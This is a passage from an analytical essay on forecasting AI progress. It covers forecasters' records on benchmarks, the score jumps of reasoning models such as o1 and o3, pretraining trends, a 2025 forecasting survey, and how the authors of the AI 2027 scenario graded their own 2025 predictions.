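Two extreme cases show the range of this effect. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The results would then favour the experts by a factor of 65. If the outcomes had been so closely linked that the least likely one guaranteed the rest, the joint probability would be that of the Olympiad gold, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, and the factor would be less than 4. The true factor is between these,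 probably much nearer the second. These results are a reason to trust the experts somewhat more on AI benchmarks, but not to dismiss the superforecasters.

Across larger sets of questions, forecasters showed no clear tendency to underestimate AI progress. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 resolved questions and found no evidence of bias for or against AI progress overall. An earlier analysis of 64 questions, which Open Philanthropy (2023) cites, found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had overestimated progress. But these sets mix benchmark scores with other measures of AI activity, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out. One person who had studied Metaculus's record was about 80% confident that its forecasts had underestimated progress on benchmarks in particular.

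Four linked questions can't establish that people generally underestimate AI, and the good forecasts for June 2023 are evidence against that claim. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* adds further evidence against it, reporting that the median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were mostly close. It is safer to conclude only that in 2021 and 2022, several separate groups of capable forecasters, including those that knew most about AI, gave too little probability to rapid gains in what language models could do, especially in mathematics.

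Other questions in the tournament resolve in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the experts gave 9%.

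## Reasoning models and the jumps of 2024 and 2025

The language models that reached Olympiad gold in July 2025 were reasoning models. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, an early version of o1, on September 12, 2024, and announced o3 on December 20. On some hard benchmarks, these models gained more in a few months than earlier ones had in years, and pretraining trends had given no sign of this jump.

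### What changed with o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes training o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. OpenAI published few details, but such training works best in mathematics and programming, where software can check the model's attempts by comparing answers with known solutions or running tests. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and drop an approach that wasn't working.

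The other change was that models used more computation when answering. Each token takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, so a model that writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 100 times as much as one that writes 500.

The scores in the table come from the announcement's appendix and are for one attempt per question. AIME is a contest for strong American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

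| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | Share of GPT-4o's mistakes that o1 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% | 72% |
| MATH | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% | 54% |
| MMLU | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% | 23% |

The gains were largest in mathematics and much smaller on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge. On some writing tasks, human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

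Using more compute at answer time could also raise a finished model's score. On AIME, o1 got 74% with one answer per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scoring function chose among 1,000. A version of o1 specialised for programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for gold. Assuming the wrong submission limit could by itself have made a forecast of this model's score wrong by 149 points.

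### Why a pretraining curve could not contain the jump

A model's score depends on at least three amounts of compute:

$$\text{score} = f(C_{\text{pre}},\, C_{\text{RL}},\, C_{\text{ans}})$$

Here $C_{\text{pre}}$ is pretraining compute, $C_{\text{RL}}$ is compute for reinforcement learning, and $C_{\text{ans}}$ is compute spent on each answer. In the models up to GPT-4o, $C_{\text{RL}}$ and $C_{\text{ans}}$ were small and did not vary much. A curve fitted to those models shows how scores change with $C_{\text{pre}}$ while the other two stay small. It contains no information about what happens when they grow, however many models of the same kind are added to the fit. With the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o1 would get the same predicted score from a curve of score against loss.

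Later data mostly fit this explanation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected the scores of thousands of open models after all stages of training. For each level of pretraining compute, it estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, then checked whether this boundary still held for models released in the following months. The boundary held fairly well on four of six benchmarks, where the share of newer models below it was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of that size can still mean that 4% of models exceed the boundary, twice the intended share.

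On the hardest problems in MATH, the boundary kept rising at fixed compute, so forecasts from pretraining compute were too low. The clearest miss came from a boundary fitted to models up to June 2024 and tested on those from July to September, before other developers could have copied o1. Better post-training was apparently already raising mathematics scores, though by much less than o1 did.

### o3 on FrontierMath

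In November 2024, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of new and very difficult mathematics problems. The best models solved less than 2% of them. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians Epoch consulted, expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. Timothy Gowers thought getting even one right was well beyond what models could do at the time.

Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%. A forecast of no change would have been 23 points too low, and the benchmark was too new to have a trend to extend. The mathematicians' remarks were less wrong than the score suggests, because they had seen only a sample of the problems, and FrontierMath also included easier ones, closer to Olympiad or undergraduate level. o3 could therefore score 25% without solving the kind of problem they had in mind.

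OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark, ran the test itself and let the model use a lot of compute to answer. When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored only about 10%, which was still five times the record from November. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more compute, better supporting software or a different set of problems.

### o3 on ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few examples of a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy. The scores for o3 come from Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The figures for o1 and for the best earlier method, a program by Jeremy Berman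 that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are from Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

| System | Year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| o1-preview and o1 | 2024 | 32% at most |
| Berman's method | 2024 | 53% |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts per task | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per task | December 2024 | 87.5% |
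| Released o3, low reasoning setting | April 2025 | 41% |
| Released o3, medium reasoning setting | April 2025 | 53% |

Extending a straight line from GPT-3 through GPT-4o gives about 6% for the end of 2024, 70 points below o3's lower score. A prediction that o3 would only match o1 would have been 44 points too low.

ARC Prize estimates that the high scores cost $26 per task with six attempts and $4,560 with 1,024, based on the later price of a related model because the preview never went on sale. Paying a person to do a task costs about $5. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the higher cost came from making more attempts, not longer ones. Using about 170 times as much compute roughly halved the number of mistakes.

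OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of ARC-AGI's public training puzzles. The benchmark's designers provide these puzzles for training, but ARC Prize had no version trained without them for comparison, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how much the puzzles had helped.

The o3 that OpenAI released in April was a different model from the one tested in December. OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, did not train it directly on ARC-AGI, and gave it less compute to answer with. At the medium setting it returned 93 of 100 answers, and ARC Prize marked the missing ones wrong. At the high setting it returned 37, of which 82% were right, so its score on the full set could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. A forecast of "o3's score on ARC-AGI" would have been hard to judge, because o3 scored 76% in December and 53% in April.

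Before o3, Chollet had argued that larger language models would not get far on ARC-AGI and that progress toward general intelligence had stalled for lack of new ideas. That claim partly held up, since GPT-4o's score of 5% shows how little scaling had achieved on these puzzles. In the December post, Chollet maintained that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to o3's scores. He had also long favoured using a neural network to guide a search through possible programs, and he suggested that o3 does something similar with chains of thought. But he suggested this after seeing the result, and he was speculating, because OpenAI had not disclosed how o3 works. He called the jump surprising and wrote that all intuitions about AI capabilities would have to change.

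In the same post, Chollet forecast that ARC-AGI-2, a harder version still in preparation, would reduce o3's score to perhaps under 30% even with high compute. The released o3 scored below 3%. This result is consistent with the forecast but is a weak test of it, because the model tested was different and had much less compute.

### GPT-4.5 missed in the other direction

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It came from a much larger pretraining run than GPT-4 and had little of the reinforcement learning that distinguished o1. The Information had reported in November 2024 that some OpenAI employees thought the model, then called Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. No numerical forecast is public, so the shortfall can't be measured in points.

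The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In data from September 2026, Epoch AI gives GPT-4o 128.8, o1 142.7 and GPT-4.5 137.6. With no change in pretraining loss, o1 gained 13.9 points over GPT-4o, while GPT-4.5, with its much larger pretraining run, gained 8.8, a little under two thirds as much. The ratio is about the same on Anthropic's modified version of the index, although Epoch AI notes that the two scales are not directly comparable.

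GPT-4.5 was slightly ahead of the trend for models without reasoning. Epoch's line through such models, from GPT-4 onward, gives 135.5 for GPT-4.5's release date, about 2 points below its actual score. The line includes GPT-4.5 itself, which slightly understates the gap. Someone who had extended past progress would not have expected a higher score.

People who were disappointed by GPT-4.5 had presumably expected another leap like the one to GPT-4, or compared it with o1, which was already available. According to a comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, GPT-4.5 looked underwhelming next to smaller models because it had not had the full benefit of reinforcement learning. Larger pretraining still improved models in early 2025, but it was no longer the quickest way to do so.

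### Could anyone have foreseen the jump?

OpenAI could have foreseen much of this progress. Its o1 announcement included two graphs of accuracy on AIME, which rose smoothly with the logarithm of the compute used in training and in answering. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview with three of the model's makers, describes how the team discovered strong scaling laws for the compute used in answering before the model's release. OpenAI also knew how much compute it planned to use for o3. It had forecast GPT-4's coding pass rates from a trend and a planned amount of compute, but it published no such forecast for o3.

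Outsiders had neither before September 12, 2024, but they did have hints. Chain-of-thought prompting had raised scores since 2022, and Chollet's post mentions a June 2023 interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hinted that the company was working on combining language models with search. An attentive outsider might have expected longer reasoning to matter eventually, which is much less specific than predicting a particular score in a particular month.

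In the 14 weeks between the announcements of o1 and o3, the public graphs of AIME scores against compute were a good reason to expect higher scores soon. But the compute axes had no numbers, and the graphs covered only AIME. To forecast o3's score on FrontierMath, an outsider would have had to guess how steep the curve was on much harder problems, how much more reinforcement learning OpenAI would do, and how much it would spend per answer. A careful forecaster could have justified a wide interval that included o3's actual score of 25%, but would have needed some luck to make 25% the central forecast.

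So the jump was partly foreseeable. People at OpenAI could see the relevant trend, and after September outsiders knew its direction. But outsiders probably could not have predicted the exact scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI from public information.

### Faster progress, but no second jump

Broader measures also show the change. The best score on Epoch's index rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 142.7 in December, a gain that would have taken about two years at the earlier rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit those three best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

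All three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, the subjects that suit reinforcement learning best. The fourth measure used WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Progress may therefore have sped up much less in areas where answers are hard to check.

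An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the break in the trend in April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with a 90% interval (March 2023 to August 2024) that also ends before the release. The method could have produced this early date even if reasoning models started the acceleration, because it assumed two lines that join at the break, which leaves no room for a sudden jump. Epoch's later fit uses two separate lines, rising by about 6 and 14 points a year, and the steeper one is 4.7 points higher when o1-preview came out. Extended backward, it meets the other line in early February 2024. Forcing the lines to join therefore tends to put the break months too early, even if the trend didn't change before September.

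In the later fit, extending the line for models without reasoning gives a forecast of about 136 for April 2025, when o3 was released. The model actually scored 147, which the line would not have reached until December 2026, 20 months later.

After the jump, progress was fast but fairly steady. In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning and large training runs. In his view, progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. Epoch's index supports this view. The full version of o1 beat the previous record by 6.0 points when it came out in December 2024, while the largest single step in 2025 was 2.8 points. Forecasters who took o3 as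 the first of many such leaps would have overestimated progress.

Companies may also have accelerated at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page begun in 2024) argues that the speed-up of 2024 was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic sped up only in late 2025. Epoch's scores roughly support this. Anthropic's best model improved by about 13.5 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and by about 23 a year from then to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, although these rates depend a lot on which models are chosen as endpoints. On this view, each company roughly doubled its pace once, probably when it scaled up reinforcement learning. A forecaster who treated the two changes as successive accelerations of the whole field would then predict too much progress.

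Epoch has extended its line for reasoning models to January 1, 2027, and forecasts 170 for that date, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176 for the next record-setting model. At the end of August 2026 the line was at 165, but the record was still Fable 5's 162.5.

### Mythos Preview and the return of pretraining

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic presented in April 2026, scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixing bugs in real software. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had scored 80.8%, so the newer model failed about two thirds fewer problems. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Opus 4.6 had not improved on its predecessor on this benchmark despite large gains elsewhere, and there was evidence that some of the benchmark's problems had leaked into training data.

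*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives its estimate of the overall jump in its title, and lists greater training compute as one likely cause. It quotes Greenblatt, who expected that larger or better pretraining caused much of the gain, and speculated from Anthropic's total computing power that Mythos had used around $10^{27}$ operations in training. Epoch's long-run trend in training compute predicts roughly that figure for 2026. If the guess is right, an outsider could have expected a model of this size by extending the trend, and the jump occurred partly because Anthropic's earlier models were well below it.

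Later disclosures clarified how much compute the earlier models used, but not how much Mythos used. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations each, in many cases far fewer. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more. Anthropic appears not to have published a figure for Mythos Preview, so Greenblatt's estimate remains a guess.

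There is better evidence that pretraining in general improved again in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The improvement began with GPT-5.3. Some of the change might be a measurement artefact, since OpenAI used a small test set and changed how its models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions this worry but doubts it explains the pattern.

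Anthropic's newest results are consistent with this. An unreleased model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored clearly higher on capability than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model.

The contribution of better pretraining to capability is harder to determine. From December 2025 to June 2026, while OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, the highest score on Epoch's index rose at about 15 points a year, hardly faster than before. The index may be too imprecise to show a change over six months, since individual scores have margins of about 3 points either way. But a forecaster who expected capability to accelerate as much as loss would have been badly wrong, at least on this measure. Better data and algorithms can also lower loss without a larger training run. Mythos is consistent with a return of gains from scale alone, but testing that explanation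 would require knowing its compute and comparing it with a smaller model trained in the same way.

### What outsiders had wrong about compute

机器之心 reports that McCandlish also said people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train Anthropic's models. Anthropic had earlier said, in a correction reproduced by Willison (2025), that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a $10^{26}$-operation model and had cost only a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch later estimated that its training took $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

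Such errors matter for forecasts that predict capability from compute, as McAleese's did for GPT-4. If outsiders overestimate every model's compute by the same factor, the error mostly cancels because the fitted line just shifts sideways, but it does not cancel if the overestimate grows over time. Suppose the index rises by 10 points while compute triples, but outsiders believe compute grew tenfold. They will conclude that a tenfold increase brings 10 points, when the correct compute figures would imply about 21. They would also overlook how much of the gain might have come from better methods, because a line relating capability to compute cannot separate the effect of methods from that of compute.

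Published losses avoid the guesswork about compute, but they leave out the effects of reinforcement learning, as Kaplan stresses. Developers can also change the number by altering their training mix or the format of the test text, according to oaoage's summary of the argument. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how quickly two companies' losses are falling but can't tell whose model has the lower loss.

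## The 2025 benchmark survey and the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Respondents predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025, and answered questions about risk, revenue and public opinion. Some responded before OpenAI announced o3, its second reasoning model, on December 20, and others responded afterward.

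### Who took part, and how they did

The survey drew 421 people, mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, reports that 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and that four fifths of those had five years or less. Half the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The respondents were therefore mostly junior people who expected fast progress, not a representative sample of AI researchers.

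The five benchmarks ask for quite different things:

- RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. The starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. Given eight hours, the median human expert scored 0.66.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 reported problems from real Python projects. The model must change the code so that it passes the project's tests.
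- Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human teams took between 2 minutes and 25 hours to solve them.
- OSWorld has about 360 everyday computer chores, such as adding page numbers to a document. Computer science students completed 72.4% of them.
- FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which o3 made its jump, has several hundred problems whose answers a program can check.

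The last column of the table gives the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Error | Intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 too low | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points too low | 70% |
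| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 13 points too low | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1 point too low | 77% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecasts were off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change would have been off by 40. The respondents' 80% intervals were also well calibrated, containing the result 81% of the time on average. In the 2021 contest, both language results had fallen outside the group's 90% interval. However, fewer than 40% of the 2025 respondents gave intervals, and five related benchmarks are a small sample.

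Some of the results are also less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score is for Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher had they been tested. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so respondents were forecasting scores on a somewhat different test. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3%, which would have made the forecast only 6 points too low.

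People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest. They scored slightly worse, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Forecasts before and after o3

The announcement of o3 during the survey raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to about 24%, which allows a rough natural experiment comparing forecasts made before and after it. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median made afterwards was about 10 points too high. The two medians were therefore roughly 10% and 50%.

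The overall median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath was nearly perfect only because it combined forecasts that were much too low with forecasts that were somewhat too high. The FrontierMath forecast would have been the survey's least accurate if the survey had closed on December 19, and about 10 points too high if it had opened on December 21.

The record rose by 22 points, but the median forecast rose by about 40, so later respondents seem to have raised their estimate of how fast scores would improve as well as the starting point. They expected a gain of about 26 points over o3's announced score, and the actual gain was 17. Part of this difference comes from a change of tester. The final result came from Epoch AI's own tests, in which o3 never scored above about 19%. Measured from 19%, the gain was 22 points, fairly close to the expected 26.

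The comparison is imperfect because the January respondents differed slightly from those in early December, and the organisers updated the survey's reference scores partway through. But a 40-point shift is too large to be explained by the change in respondents.

The Epoch AI analyst also overreacted to o3. In May 2025 he expected FrontierMath scores to clearly pass 50% by the end of the year, and looking back, he thinks even 75% was a reasonable forecast at the time. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most graduate problems would score near 75%. The reasoning failed partly because these levels don't separate the problems models can solve from those they can't. A model can sometimes guess the answer to a hard problem from an informal argument, without doing the mathematics the problem's author intended.

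On RE-Bench, forecasts made after the announcement were generally higher as well.

### Why the Cybench forecast was too low

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts in writing, and Epoch AI found two common mistakes in the explanations for Cybench. Some respondents cited the difficulty of the tasks and did not extrapolate from the existing trend. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because a model good at hacking competitions would attract scrutiny, but companies published them anyway. The top score came from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up.

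The organisers had also given respondents a starting score that was too low. The survey listed the record as 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later learned that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to the correct record would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. Respondents may not have made their forecasts by adding a gain to the record, but this explanation is at least as good as the ones in their written comments, and it doesn't assume that they made a mistake.

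### Three forecasts of SWE-bench Verified

The survey was one of three forecasts from early 2025 that put the best SWE-bench Verified score in the high 80s. The others were a statistical extrapolation and AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027.

The extrapolation is by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They did not know how much compute most frontier models had used, so they started from release dates. They first fitted a straight line to the Elo ratings of the best models over time. These ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score:

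$$E = ct + d \qquad\qquad y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(gE+h)}}$$

Here $t$ is the release date, $E$ the rating, $y$ the benchmark score, and the other letters are fitted constants.

They had chosen this method after backtesting six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from release dates and 11.9 for predicting them directly from compute. A variant that replaced Elo with a general score calculated from other benchmarks had a lower error, 8.2 points, but many frontier models lacked the results needed to calculate that score. Some of the backtests covered only about two months, so they provided little evidence about how accurate a forecast for the following January would be.

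Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified because elicitation affects scores on this benchmark so much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their own simple software for running the agent, and 62.2% with the best public system. The low-elicitation forecast extrapolates only from the results with the simple software, while the high-elicitation forecast also uses the best public scores.

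| Forecast | Made in | For | Predicted score | Best score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey median | Nov 2024 to Jan 2025 | End of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues, high elicitation | February 2025 | January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| Pimpale and colleagues, low elicitation | February 2025 | January 2026 | 54% | not comparable | |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points too high |

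The record scores were 27 points above the low-elicitation forecast, but they came from much better software, so they do not show that the forecast was too low. Testing the forecast would require running the January 2026 models with the original simple setup.

AI 2027 had the largest error even though it forecast only a few months ahead. It predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but the record, set by Claude Opus 4.1, reached only 74.5%.

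The three forecasts are less independent than they look. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean worked on both the survey and AI 2027, and all the forecasters saw the same public scores. Their agreement on a figure between 85% and 88% was therefore weak evidence that it was right.

The overshoot probably had several causes. OpenAI had announced 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues did not accept it as the record because it counted the best of five attempts. The best accepted score was 62% in December 2024 and only 70% by May, so any forecast that started from 72% started too high. This explains only a little of AI 2027's error, since adding its forecast gain of 13 points to 70% still gives 83%.

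In their written reasons, respondents argued that reasoning models suit programming, that companies work hard to raise this score, and that benchmarks usually saturate quickly once scores climb steeply. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly correct and is puzzled that the score was not closer to 90%. Between 5% and 10% of the problems seem to be faulty, which is too few to explain a score of 81%. But when Epoch AI pooled its own tests of many models, it found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of them. A single model would have had to beat that combined result to reach the survey's forecast. Respondents who expected saturation were right that scores would rise, but they overlooked how hard the last problems were, which is another reason the forecast was too high.

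The high-elicitation forecast may have had its own problem. Record scores had risen partly because developers wrote better software around the models, and extending a curve fitted to those scores means assuming that such gains will continue at the same pace.

Some forecasts made before the o3 announcement were also too high. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third in the survey, registered forecasts on December 13, a week before the announcement. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reported overestimating results on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath.

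The errors at the end of 2025 were small when measured in time. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April 2026, so models passed the survey's predicted 88% at most about three months late. Pimpale and colleagues had predicted a score of 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. That forecast was off by about a month at most, unless leaked problems inflated the Mythos score. Models reached AI 2027's predicted 85% at least half a year late.

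The same extrapolation was too low on the other two benchmarks. Its high-elicitation forecast for Cybench was 66%, and the actual score was 82%. It predicted 0.73 on RE-Bench, where the actual score was 1.13 and the survey's median forecast was 1.1. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because most of their data predated reasoning models. They had also noted that nobody had put much effort into eliciting good performance on RE-Bench. The survey respondents came much closer on that benchmark, perhaps because they could take reasoning models into account.

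### How the authors graded AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its authors included many specific predictions for 2025 so they could check them later. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo concluded that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted.

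For each prediction, they estimated a multiplier, where 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. They then averaged within categories, such as compute or revenue, and took the mean or median of the categories. This gave between 58% and 66%, depending on the choices. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which had grown mostly as expected and which they considered less informative about the pace of capabilities. The choice is sensible and goes against their own interest, but with a different averaging method the 65% could easily have been 80%.

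The multipliers varied widely. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Lifland explained in comments on the blog Second Thoughts that valuation scored 44% and that revenue and valuation averaged 80%, which implies about 116% for revenue.

The survey's respondents did much worse on revenue. Their median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $16 billion, but the actual total was $30.4 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion instead of the actual end-of-2024 figure of about $6.4 billion. But the forecast would have been too low even with the correct starting figure, because many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

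The lowest multiplier, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up the company's own software research. The AI Futures Project thinks that grade is arguably too harsh. After the project wrote the scenario, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, published a trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The trial led the project to lower its estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025, but the project graded progress from the old estimate.

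An invented example shows how much the choice of starting value matters. Suppose the scenario predicts that the speed-up will rise from 1.3 times to 1.6 times, and the forecasters later decide that it really started at 1.1 and is now 1.35. Measured from 1.3, the gain is 0.05, or 17% of the predicted 0.3. Measured from 1.1, it is 0.25, or 83%. By the second measure, progress was nearly as fast as predicted, but the forecasters had still overestimated the starting level, which affects when AI would do most of the research.

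They also found a mistake in the published graph of the scenario's forecast for METR's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of programming task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At the 80% success rate, time horizons had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model from April 2025, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the incorrectly drawn curve on the graph.

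The 0.66 is the fairer grade for the published forecast, since readers saw that curve in advance. The 1.04 is a better test of the model behind it. But the authors picked that run from many because it reached superhuman programming in March 2027, as the scenario does, so the match supports that run and not the model as a whole.

Most of the written predictions also held up, according to the authors. AI 2027 predicted that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable in 2025, with personal assistants struggling to attract users while programming agents began to change the profession. It also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the actual lead was two months at most. Written predictions are much easier to grade generously than benchmark scores, and the authors were grading their own. They admit that some, such as the description of how companies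 train models, were already true when they published the scenario.

In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. This does not mean progress had sped up by the same amount, because the project had also changed its calculation. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench forecast, one of the clearest misses, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also graded the speed-up of research separately for public and internal models. However, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario's predictions, and by the spring valuations had roughly caught up with them.

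The new evaluation found that the scenario's largest error was about public concern, which had not risen as predicted, according to a survey question. The scenario also predicted that by mid-2026 China's government would have merged the leading AI projects and made acquiring compute a top priority, but it had apparently done neither. The prediction that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the evaluation's estimate of seven months.

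In the scenario, programming is fully automated in early 2027, about 21 months after publication. If the whole scenario runs at a constant 65% of its planned speed, this would take about 32 months and happen in late 2027. At 75%, it would happen in mid-2027. The authors treat this scaling as one method among several, and in February they added a further delay because they expected compute to grow more slowly.

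### OpenAI's risk levels

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models, on a scale from low to critical. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance that autonomy would. Both rose to medium. Another question asked about persuasion, but OpenAI stopped tracking it, so nobody could score that forecast.

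The median forecast was only a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. Epoch AI counts the rise as having happened, which gives a Brier score of 0.49, worse than a 50% forecast would have scored.

A model could reach the high level either by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that models would not come up with truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But it judges that GPT-5.2 could meaningfully help beginners, which was enough to reach the high level. Respondents also overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to report higher risk, as they had with Cybench.

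This outcome is less clear-cut than a benchmark score, partly because a risk level depends on the company's judgement about its own model. OpenAI also replaced its risk framework in April 2025, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that they would not be able to resolve the question. Within weeks of the survey's end, however, OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats.

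### Biology experts and the virology test

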